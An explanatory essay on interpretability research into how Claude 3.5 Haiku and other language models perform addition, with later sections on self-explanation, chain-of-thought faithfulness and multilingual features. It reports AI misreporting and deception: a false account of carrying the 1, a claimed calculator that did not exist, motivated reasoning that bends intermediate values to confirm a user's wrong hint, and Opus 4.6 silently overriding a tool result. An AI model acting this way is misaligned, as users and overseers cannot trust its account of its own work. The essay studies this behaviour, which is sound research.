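Features whose plots show stripes are "add" features, which represent a property of one number that the model is about to add. Those with points or spots are lookup-table features, which respond to a combination of two inputs. Those with diagonals are "sum" features. Most of the important features fit one of these groups, but some were active on nearly every addition prompt, and others had irregular plots that mixed several patterns. The irregular features had less influence on the answer.

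One further plot shows which number tokens directly activate a feature, and another shows which number tokens the feature directly makes more likely as output. A feature for "sum = _5", for example, should make 5, 15, 25 and so on more likely.

### The last digit and the approximate size

The last-digit path started with features for "ends in 6" at the token "36" and "ends in 9" at the token "59". Attention carried this information to the "=" token, where most of the computation took place. There, the "ends in 9" feature activated "add _9". Together, "add _9" and the information from 36 activated the lookup-table feature "_6 + _9", which in turn activated "sum = _5". Lindsey and colleagues compare this step to the one-digit addition table that many people know by heart. The model had memorised a small table that applies to many sums, rather than the answer to this one.

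Other features tracked approximate size. "Add ~57" fed into "~36 + ~60", which fed into "sum ~92". A parallel path used even coarser features, such as "~40 + ~50". These labels roughly describe broad activation patterns, so it doesn't matter that 36 + 60 is actually 96, not 92. The last-digit and magnitude paths met at "sum = _95", a feature for sums whose last two digits are 95, and the model answered "95".

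Neither kind of information is enough by itself. A last digit of 5 leaves every number from 5 to 195 that ends in 5, and an estimate of about 92 leaves several neighbouring numbers. But numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, the closest number with the right last digit must be the answer. Here that number is 95, which is 3 away from 92. The next closest, 85, is 7 away.

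The model can apply both constraints by adding scores. As an invented example, suppose the magnitude path gives each number 10 points minus its distance from 92, and the last-digit path gives 5 points to every number ending in 5. Then 92 scores 10, 85 scores 3 + 5 = 8, and 95 scores 7 + 5 = 12, so the model answers 95. With only the magnitude path, it would answer 92.

This method does not require the model to carry the 1, although the model mentioned doing so when asked how it got its answer. "_6 + _9" leads only to a final 5 and does not record that 6 and 9 make more than 10. The magnitude path already includes the extra ten in its estimate because it works with 36 and 59 as whole quantities, whereas adding only their tens digits would give 80.

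### Why there is a lookup step

The model goes through "_6 + _9" to reach "sum = _5". Ameisen and colleagues show that a single feature could not compute "sum = _5" directly from the two numbers.

Before any feature at the "=" token has combined the two numbers, the residual stream there contains some information about a and some information about b, added together. A feature takes a weighted sum of this and adds a constant, which makes its pre-activation an affine function of its inputs:

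f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

Here u(a) is the contribution of the first number, v(b) is the contribution of the second, and c is the constant. The functions u and v can be as complicated as training makes them, but each depends on only one of the numbers. It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides equal u(1) + u(2) + v(3) + v(4) + 2c.

Now suppose there were a feature for "the sum is 5", with a threshold of 1. It would have to be active on both 1+4 and 2+3. If its pre-activations there were 1.2 and 1.4, they would add up to 2.6. The values for 1+3 and 2+4 would then also add up to 2.6, so at least one of them would have to be above 1. The feature would therefore be active on a sum of 4 or 6, so it would not be a feature for 5. The same happens with any other values and any other threshold.

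Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. If a feature computed in one step is active at two opposite corners of a rectangle in an operand plot, it must also be active at one or both of the other corners, so its plot cannot show a clean diagonal line.

A feature for "the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9" avoids this problem. If each condition contributes 1 when met and 0 otherwise, a threshold of 1.5 makes the feature active only when both are met. The feature is active on 36+59 and 16+29. It should also be active on the other two corners of that rectangle, 36+29 and 16+59, since their numbers also end in 6 and 9.

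Once the threshold has turned each lookup-table feature on or off, a later feature can add up their outputs. The "sum = _5" feature can take input from "_6 + _9", "_8 + _7", "_4 + _1" and other pairs whose sums end in 5, which produces the diagonals that were impossible in one step. Neurons in an ordinary MLP layer have the same constraint as transcoder features, so the original model also needs something between copying the two numbers to "=" and representing a property of their sum, and the lookup step is not just a product of the method for making graphs.

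### Suppressing one path at a time

If the model computes the last digit and the size of the sum separately, it should be possible to disrupt one without the other. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing one supernode at a time.

Suppressing the last-digit feature of either number weakened "_6 + _9", "sum = _5" and "sum = _95", but left "sum ~92" and the rest of the magnitude path mostly intact. Suppressing "~30" or "~59", the features for the rough sizes of the two numbers, weakened the magnitude features but did not affect the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the two paths were separate in the original model as well as in the graph.

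The answers themselves are harder to explain. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. When they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91. The first answer looks as if the model had lost the 6 and added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But by the same rule the second answer should have been 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

There is some reason to expect 98, because "add _9" connects positively to the lookup-table feature "_9 + _9" as well as to "_6 + _9". With the 6 suppressed, "_9 + _9" could have taken over. But "add _9" also connects to "_0 + _9", which would have led to 99, and nothing similar accounts for 91. With ten possible last digits, it would not be very surprising if one of two results fit a simple rule by chance. Ameisen and colleagues advise being skeptical of this sort of numerology. Both answers still support the more basic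 claim that the model can get the last digit wrong and the size about right.

Suppressing the lookup-table feature "_6 + _9" spread the model's answer over a range of about five numbers, which shows roughly how precise the magnitude path was. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so the estimate was precise enough for the last digit to determine the answer. Suppressing "sum = _95" spread the answer over a wider band, which the researchers think may have come from the "sum ~92" features.

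### Do the same connections serve other sums?

These interventions were all on 36+59. To find out whether the circuit was more general, Ameisen and colleagues looked at virtual weights, which measure how strongly one feature can influence another through the residual stream at the same token. The virtual weight between a source s and a target t is

V(s, t) = (sum of s's output vectors for the layers before t) · (t's encoder vector)

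Virtual weights, unlike the edges of an attribution graph, do not depend on the prompt. They are usually hard to interpret because millions of features share the residual stream, and many pairs have large weights between them without ever being active together. The researchers avoided most of this interference by keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts.

Most of the remaining connections made sense. "_6 + _9" fed into features for sums ending in 15, 25, 35 and so on, which presumably activate when the magnitude path also supports them. "Add _9" fed into lookup-table features for other digits. "~36 + ~60" took input from "add ~57" and from an "add ~62" feature that was not active on 36+59.

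The circuit for 36+59 therefore seems to be part of a larger network, in which each feature is used for many sums. The researchers also found that almost no features represented the complete answer before the very last layers. Virtual weights are weaker evidence than interventions because they show which features can influence each other, but not how much they do on a given sum. The smaller 18-layer model had the same overall structure, and 2,931 of its features were prominent on two-digit addition.

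### A journal citation

Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup-table feature "_6 + _9" was also active in texts that contain no addition problem. In many of the passages that activated it most strongly, there was a reason involving 6 + 9 for the next token to end in 5.

One passage was a table of astronomical observations. The earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest had started at minute 6, so the model could predict that it would end at minute 45. Another was a table of business costs that rose by nearly $9,000 a month. The last figure was $26,880, so the next would begin with 35.

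Academic citations were a common case. One passage cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, from 1995. *Polymer* has published one volume a year since 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, here 1959 + 36 = 1995. In the attribution graph, features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0 replaced one of the numbers being added. They combined with five features also active in ordinary sums, including "add _6", "_6 + _9" and "~36 + ~60".

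The researchers gave the model the citation up to the "1" of "1995", so it had to supply the rest of the year. They then suppressed "_6 + _9", or replaced it with "_9 + _9".

| Year | No change | "_6 + _9" suppressed | "_6 + _9" replaced with "_9 + _9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 0.1% | 22.2% | 2.2% |
| 1994 | 0.4% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 1995 | 98.6% | below 2% | 18.2% |
| 1997 | 0.1% | 54.8% | 7.2% |
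| 1998 | 0.1% | 8.5% | 66.6% |

Suppressing the feature removed the correct last digit, but the model still predicted a year in the 1990s, much as suppressing the last digit in 36+59 had kept the answer between 90 and 99. Replacing it with a feature for 9 + 9 changed the most likely year to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18. This result is clearer than the 98 and 91 above, because the researchers chose which digits to insert instead of removing one and seeing what was left.

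The model may well have seen this citation, or others from the same volume, during training. But if it had only been recalling the year, a feature from two-digit addition should not have affected its answer, and a different addition feature would have been even less likely to produce 1998. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognised that a citation called for addition and how it worked out which numbers to add.

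### Storing an intermediate result

In these examples, the model should write the sum next, but that isn't always the case. To complete the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model has to add 4 and 5 and then write 27, not 9.

In the attribution graph for this prompt, a lookup-table feature for 4 + 5 directly raised the probability of "9", which would have been the wrong answer. It also helped to activate features that used 9 as an input to the multiplication. One of these was a lookup-table feature for 3 × 9, which promoted "27" with support from features for "multiply by 3" and "multiple of 9".

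Another group of features responded to expressions in which a sum is about to be multiplied. They helped activate both lookup-table features, and they also activated a feature that seems to represent a 9 computed as an intermediate step. The same addition feature can therefore contribute to a final answer or to a longer calculation, depending on what else is active.

It is less clear what stopped the model from writing "9". The intermediate-step feature suppresses "9" more than any other token, so its role might have been to cancel the direct push towards "9". But its effect in this graph was weak. The strongest inputs against "9" came from error nodes, so the graph leaves this mostly unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues present the graph as suggestive and don't claim that this suppression mattered in the original model.

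### A bag of heuristics

Researchers using different tools had already found signs of parallel methods for addition in other language models. Nikankin and colleagues asked whether models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or by memorising examples. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four open models (Llama 3 in two sizes, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J), focusing mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

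They swapped activations between prompts and found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the computation in the middle and late MLP layers. Many of these neurons had recognisable patterns in their operand plots. For 226 − 68, for example, one active neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and promoted the numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, to certain last digits or to the size of one operand. An automated procedure assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such type.

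Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron makes a range of possible answers slightly more likely, and the right answer becomes the most likely because it fits more of the heuristics than any other number. The magnitude and last-digit paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku work in much the same way. Ameisen and colleagues say their findings broadly agree with this, and match their "add" and "sum" features to heuristics that respond to the operands and to the result.

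To test whether the heuristics mattered, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of heuristic. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that heuristic should apply, and generally fell less on other problems. The model usually still answered correctly because the remaining heuristics supported the right answer.

When Llama 3 got a problem wrong, the neurons that applied to it gave the correct answer a little less support in total than they did on problems it got right. The errors were not due to too few heuristics applying, since slightly more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong. Public checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training show that its heuristics developed gradually. They were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, and did not replace an earlier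 method.

These results are useful support for the Claude findings because Nikankin and colleagues studied plain neurons rather than using a cross-layer transcoder, which could in principle split one computation into parts that do not exist in the original model. However, they studied different models, so their evidence is about how language models tend to add, not about Claude 3.5 Haiku in particular.

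### Addition with waves

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar division of labour using Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves that each repeat after a fixed distance, called the period. A wave with a period of 2 can separate even numbers from odd ones, and a wave with a period of 10 can pick out a last digit. A wave with a period of several hundred changes slowly, so it can show roughly how large a number is but not its exact value.

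Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It answered 99.7% correctly. For this example, where the answer is 108, they found that some layers made all numbers close to 108 more likely, while others did so for every number with the same remainder as 108 when divided by 2, 5 or 10. The model's final scores across possible answers can be broken down into waves, and the sum of the five largest was enough to single out 108.

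They tested the two roles by filtering out some of the waves:

- Without the slow waves in the MLP layers, accuracy fell to 36%. The model was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right.
- Without the fast waves in the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78%. The errors were smaller than 6, so the size was about right but the last digit was not.

These are the errors one would expect if Claude's circuit lost its magnitude path or its last-digit path. If an unaltered model uses the same method and its estimate of the size is too far off, it should pick a neighbouring number with the right last digit and miss by exactly ten. Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's errors were multiples of ten, as were 87% of PaLM 2's and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. For the closed models, this is only indirect evidence, because a mistake in carrying could also produce an error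 of ten.

The number embeddings seem to be an important source of the fast waves. A GPT-2-XL trained only on addition did not develop these waves. It got 94% of answers right, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained the same way got 54% right, but it got 100% right when the researchers gave it number embeddings from a model trained on general text.

### The Clock algorithm

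Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went further and proposed a full algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same range of sums that Ameisen and colleagues used, from 0+0 to 99+99. They found that these models represent a number a as a combination of nine values: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

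Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock that goes round once every T numbers. With a itself as a further dimension, the numbers lie along a kind of helix. To add two numbers, the model turns each hand by the sum of the two angles, which is why the method is known as the "Clock" algorithm. Earlier researchers had found it in small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. For 36+59, it would work as follows:

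| Period of the hand | Turn for 36 | Turn for 59 | Final position | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | The last two digits are 95 |

The slowest hand would be enough only if the model could read it perfectly, because it moves just 3.6 degrees from one number to the next. An error of 10 degrees would change the answer by almost three. The hand with a period of 10 moves 36 degrees per number, so the same error would still leave it closest to the right digit. As in Claude's circuit, a rough measure of size and an exact last digit together determine the answer.

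Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by running a model on one sum and replacing its activations for the first number with the values the helix predicts for another number. This moved the model towards the answer for the new number almost as well as copying the real activations did. In GPT-J, they also traced the computation through the layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moved the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combined them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turned that into an answer.

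One step is missing. The position of a clock hand for a + b depends on products of the positions for a and b:

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use identities like this one, but they could not find the multiplication inside GPT-J. The parallelogram constraint helps explain why this step is difficult. An ordinary neuron receives a contribution from *a* plus a contribution from *b*, and no single neuron can turn these into a property of the sum. Lookup-table features are one way around this limit, so they may be the kind of intermediate step that the Clock account lacks, though nobody has shown that GPT-J has them.

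The answer could differ between architectures. Llama 3.1 8B has gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, so the constraint does not apply in the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two models, and suggested gating as the reason.

### How far do these accounts conflict?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation, and that Fourier features are only part of a more complex mechanism, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark see the Clock as striking evidence that models trained on ordinary text learn mathematical algorithms. Yet both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both found that about 1% of the neurons performed most of the computation.

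Much of the disagreement is about how to describe those neurons. Researchers can describe a neuron that is active whenever the first number ends in 6 as either a heuristic for last digits or a wave with a period of 10. Ameisen and colleagues treat the accounts as complementary, and say that their own features amount to high-precision and low-precision versions of the Clock method. Some of their important features have operand plots like those of the neurons Kantamneni and Tegmark describe with waves.

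Redescribing the features does not remove every difference between the two accounts. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for numbers that begin with certain digits, such as "9_" or "95_", and these do not correspond to waves of any simple period. In GPT-J, replacing the important neurons' inputs with the values predicted by the Clock account preserved only about 75% of their performance. The helix also did worse than a simple statistical baseline on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model combines. If so, their account and the bag of heuristics are fairly similar.

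The studies disagree more directly about attention. Zhou and colleagues found that the attention layers in GPT-2-XL did most of the computation for the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads in GPT-J mainly moved information and the MLPs did the adding, which is closer to what was found in Claude. GPT-2-XL had extra training on addition and GPT-J did not, so each finding could be right for its own model. Claude's attribution graphs can't settle the disagreement, because they treat the attention patterns as fixed and look for intermediate steps only in the MLP layers.

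All of these models read a number like 59 as one token, but Google's Gemma 2 9B reads it as a 5 followed by a 9, so it must either combine the digits or add them separately. Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models that split numbers into digits may add differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar problem when a sum is too long to fit in one token, because it has to write the first digits of the answer before the last ones.

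## Does the model describe its own arithmetic correctly?

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered "95". When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens (3+5+1=9). This is the method taught in schools, but the graph for "calc: 36+59=" shows two parallel paths instead.

The conversation was worded differently from that prompt, so the model might have used a different method. To check, the researchers also made a graph for the conversation, tracing back from "95". They found the same input, "add", lookup-table and "sum" features as in the first graph.

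They attribute the mismatch to the model learning the two skills in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until it predicted the right numbers, and nothing in that process required its method to match the explanations. Anthropic's summary for general readers is more cautious, saying only that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) similarly argues that models give textbook accounts of multiplication but complete a different memorised pattern when they attempt it. It also claims that language models have no general arithmetic circuits, which seems too strong for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose lookup-table features worked across many sums.

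### Which parts of the explanation were wrong?

The first step of the explanation was partly right. The model combined the 6 and the 9, but only to get the final digit, 5, and not the full sum, 15. The other two steps, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, do not appear in the graph.

The earlier interventions on the shorter prompt support this. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carry, and without it the answer would be in the eighties. But when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed either number's last digit, the model's wrong answers were still in the nineties. The researchers did not report the same interventions for the conversation.

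The graph could still have missed a carry, since error nodes contain computation that nobody has interpreted. Two studies of Llama 3 8B give some reason to take this seriously. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) decoded carries from the model's activations with linear probes. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) intervened on individual digits, including cases where a new tens digit should also have raised the hundreds digit. It concluded that the circuits for different digits work largely independently and that separate mechanisms probably handle carries.

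However, a model may contain information about a carry without using it. A probe could recover the carry in 36+59 from the "_6 + _9" feature alone, because adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 always produces one. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested whether Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, used its carry information. After finding that probes could decode the carries, he tried to change them, using pairs of problems in which a different carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer.

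One method, which learns what part of an activation to swap between two problems, produced the predicted answer in only 1 of 64 pairs for an early version of the model and 8 of 64 for the final version. Replacing whole activations never worked. Dalton notes that the interventions may have been in the wrong place, so these results don't show that the carries were unused. Claude 3.5 Haiku could also have a hidden carry, but it would have to exist alongside the magnitude path, which the model's explanation left out.

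### A report or a justification?

"How did you get that?" can be a request for the process someone used or for a reason to believe the answer. A parent who knows a sum by heart might still explain it to a child by carrying the 1. If the model's reply was this kind of justification, it is valid, because the steps do give 95. But the model wrote that it "added" and "carried", which most users would take as an account of what it had done.

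Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model has a capability without "metacognitive" insight into it, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one reply to one question. The reply described the process inaccurately, but the model might have done better if the researchers had asked it to choose between several methods, or warned it that it might not have used the one taught in schools. A single exchange also doesn't show how often such descriptions are wrong.

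### What could the model know about its earlier computation?

When the model wrote its explanation, its attention layers still had access to the activations that produced "95", including "sum ~92". To describe its method, the model would have needed attention heads that retrieved this information and later layers that turned it into words. A layer can read only what earlier layers wrote at previous positions, so if information first appears late in the network, few layers remain to turn it into a description.

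Training may put little pressure on a model to develop a mechanism for reporting how it does arithmetic, because the numbers and the answer already in the conversation are enough to write a convincing explanation.

Some models do consult their earlier states in other situations. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Claude models a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". Asked whether they had meant to say it, the models typically called it an accident. He then repeated the conversation but added a vector representing "bread" to the activations from before the forced answer. The models more often accepted the word as intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the forced answer did not have a similar effect, so the models seem to have been checking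 their earlier activations for what they had been about to say.

Retrieving an intended word is easier than describing how it was chosen. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this distinction for people, who may correctly report what they considered in a decision but be mistaken about how it influenced them. Similarly, a model could retrieve "95", or even "about 92", without representing that it had combined an estimate with a last digit.

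### Do models introspect at all?

Researchers disagree about what would count as introspection in a language model. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a fairly lenient standard, which requires a relevant causal connection between an internal state or process and the model's report of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds probably fails even this test, because the model would presumably have given the same account whatever method it had used.

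Lindsey's standard is stricter. The description must be accurate, it must change if the internal state changes, and the model must not be able to infer it from its earlier output. The model must also represent that it is in that state, instead of just turning an impulse to say a word into the word.

In his main experiment, Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. On some trials he added a vector for one of 50 randomly chosen words. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Without an injection, the production models gave no false positives in 100 trials. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the other models performance did not closely follow general capability. Lindsey warns that even when a model names the right concept, the rest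 of its description may be invented, and he lists calculation among the things models can describe incorrectly.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model that detects an injection may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added a third kind of trial, which left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", but they often labelled the new trials as injections too. When "prompt manipulation" was offered as a separate choice, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that there was no intervention. The researchers could not repeat the test on Lindsey's version of Claude, which is not available outside Anthropic.

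Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models, so the task did not require knowledge of internal states. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* raises the same general problem, that a model may correctly answer questions about itself in ways that look quite different from introspection.

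*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) presents a more positive view. It finds that, before answering, models process information about an injected state and control whether to express it, rather than turning the disturbance directly into a report. On this account, detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection instead of an alternative to it.

This disagreement has limited relevance to arithmetic. Even if Lindsey's interpretation is right, his experiments show only that the models detected the presence of a concept. To describe how they add, the models would have to detect how several features had worked together, which is harder and which the experiments did not test.

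### Three cases of written reasoning

The explanation of 36+59 came after the answer, so it could not have affected it. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes its steps before the answer, and each step becomes part of the input for what it writes next. Such reasoning could be faithful, meaning that it matches the computation that produced the answer, but it doesn't have to be. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In all three, the model wrote an 8 as the first decimal of an intermediate result, but it produced the 8 in different ways.

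The first problem was floor(5 × √0.64), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The user claimed to have worked it out by hand and gotten 4. The model wrote that √0.64 is 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the answer. It had calculated the root as it said. In the attribution graph for the "8" in 0.8, features for "64" and for taking a square root activated a feature for "√64 is 8", which promoted "8".

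The second problem replaced the square root with cos(23423), which the model could not calculate directly, and gave no suggested answer. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and got −0.8939, which led to a final answer of −5. The graph contained features for "0" and for decimals beginning with 0, but no visible calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of saying something without regard for whether it is true. They acknowledge that the graph may have missed something, such as the model favouring digits that are common in cosines, which are more often close to 1 or −1 than to 0.

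In the third case, the user asked the same cosine question but again claimed to have got 4. This time the model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by 5 and said the result confirmed the user's calculation. The graph showed the model working backwards, which the researchers call motivated reasoning. The 4 came from the user's hint, and the 5 came from the problem and from the model's own earlier statement that it would multiply by 5. Together with features for division, these activated a feature for "4/5 is 0.8", which promoted "8".

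To test the third graph, the researchers stopped the model just after "cos(23423) ≈ 0." and suppressed five groups of features, one at a time, at −5 times their original activation: "4", "5", "divide by 5", "4/5 is 0.8" and "say 8". Without intervention, the most likely next token was "8", with a probability of 67%. After each suppression, a token other than "8" became the most likely. In three cases it was "4", with a probability between 80% and 97%. The model may have been copying the hint without dividing it first.

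### Changing the hint

Lindsey and colleagues then changed the answer the user claimed to have found. If the model was calculating, its intermediate result should stay the same. If it was working backwards from the user's answer, h, it should write h/5 as the value of the cosine.

| User's answer | Cosine the model wrote | Final answer | Square root the model wrote | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
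| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

The model's value for the cosine followed the hint every time, while its value for the square root never changed. With the wrong hints, the model second-guessed itself on the square root problem and twice made odd remarks about an incorrect original calculation, but it still arrived at 4.

This is the strongest evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful, because it does not depend on the transcoder or on feature labels. The graph adds an account of how the hint produced the intermediate value but does not explain why the model attended to the hint.

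The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. When the user suggested 3, the model gave the right answer but the wrong cosine. Someone who checked only final answers would have counted this as a success.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the examples as somewhat artificial. They also had a clear guess about what they would find, and auditing reasoning without one would be harder. The examples show that a graph can sometimes distinguish faithful from unfaithful reasoning, but they don't show how common either is.

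### Do written steps matter more in reasoning models?

Hints have the same effect in other models. Dalton cites studies by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), which found that models often changed their answer because of a hint without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues studied reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, so this training evidently does not eliminate these omissions.

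Dalton tested whether writing out steps affects the answer, using sums of two to six digits. He compared three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from successive stages of training: imitation of example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Only the final version became significantly more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, by 6.2 percentage points, but its gain was not significantly larger than the first version's. When Dalton gave each version's reasoning to the others, all three were more accurate with the final version's reasoning.

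He also blocked the models' attention to one written step at a time and measured how much their later predictions changed. Steps that applied a carry or split up a number mattered more in the second and third versions than in the first. Steps that repeated the problem or formatted the answer mattered little in any version. So carrying the 1 can be a real part of a model's calculation when the model writes that step down before answering, even though no such step was visible when Claude 3.5 Haiku added in a single forward pass.

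Dalton treats steps that affect the answer as more likely to be faithful, but does not claim that this proves they are. In the cosine example, the model invented the value 0.8 and then multiplied it by 5, so the value could affect the final answer even though the written step misrepresented it as a calculated cosine.

### Can training improve self-explanation?

If models give poor explanations because they have only learned to imitate human ones, training them on correct descriptions of their own computations might help. Li, Guo and colleagues tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), using existing interpretability methods to get the correct answers. They trained models on three kinds of questions: what a feature represents, how changes to internal activations affect the output, and which input tokens influenced an answer. After training on tens of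 thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions of these kinds. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was significantly more capable. This suggests that models have some useful access to their own internals, although the researchers attribute only part of the improvement to that access.

Other experiments test knowledge of a learned rule. In one described by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors. The models then reported those weights accurately, although the prompt did not reveal them. Plunkett and colleagues accept that the models may have been recalling stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing their decisions as they made them. Stored knowledge would be enough for a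 model to describe its usual method of addition correctly, but not to tell whether it had used that method on a particular sum.

*Introspective Interpretability* argues for training models so that their descriptions agree with their behaviour and mechanisms, and notes that training can change either the descriptions or what they describe. For 36+59, developers could teach the model to describe its two paths, or try to make it add the way it already says it does. The second option might produce a more understandable model, but it would mean changing a method that already works.

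### Are newer models better at explaining arithmetic?

None of these studies compares a newer model's explanation of how it added two numbers with a trace of the computation. The tests of injected concepts and trained explanations did not include arithmetic, so better performance on them does not show whether newer models describe their own arithmetic correctly.

The closest evidence comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who examined a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a result. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

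An attribution graph showed that Opus 4.6 had worked out the answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, it attended to both the tool's result and its own, but more strongly to its own. The model could therefore retrieve and use an earlier calculation, but it did not tell the user where the number came from. This was also a single example, and nobody asked the model to explain its method.

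Asking a newer model the original question would be a less reliable test, because Anthropic published its account of the two paths in March 2025 and a model trained on later text could have learned to repeat it. To rule this out, researchers would need to change how the model performs a calculation and see whether its description changes too.

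## Does the model use the same features in English, French and Chinese?

The "_6 + _9" feature was active in plain sums, astronomical tables and journal citations. A feature for "small" could be just as general and work in every language Claude 3.5 Haiku reads. Or the model could have learned separate features for "small", "petit" and "小", each in its own circuit.

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next word had to be the answer.

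| Language | Prompt | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | The opposite of "small" is " | large |
| French | Le contraire de "petit" est " | grand |
| Chinese | "小"的反义词是" | 大 (big) |

### Operation, operand and language

The computation has three parts: an operation (finding an antonym), an operand ("small") and an output language. In all three attribution graphs, features for "small" and for "antonym" led to "say large" features. The researchers labelled these features multilingual because they were active on text in many languages.

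Other features at the last token tracked the language of the text. For example, some respond to an opening quotation mark in French text, and others to the beginning of a French document. Together with the "say large" features, these activated features for saying "large" in French, which promoted the output "grand". The English and Chinese graphs had a similar structure.

The word "contraire" is split into two tokens, "contr" and "aire". The French graph shows that the model combined them before the multilingual features became active.

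The graphs leave out an important step because they hold attention patterns fixed, and the "antonym" features acted on "large" partly by changing where attention heads attended. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later described a way to add explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Without such an explanation, the evidence for the link from "antonym" to "large" comes mainly from interventions.

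### Three swaps

Lindsey and colleagues tried to change each part of the computation while leaving the other two alone.

To change the operation from antonym to synonym, the researchers traced the English prompt 'A synonym of "small" is "' and found synonym features in the middle layers at the last token, the same place as the antonym features. They then suppressed the antonym features in each of the three original prompts and inserted the synonym features.

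To swap the operand, the researchers traced the English prompt with "hot" in place of "small". Many early features seemed to respond simply to one word or the other, so the researchers chose the features with the most influence on the answer. These represented size for "small" and temperature for "hot". The researchers swapped them at the word itself.

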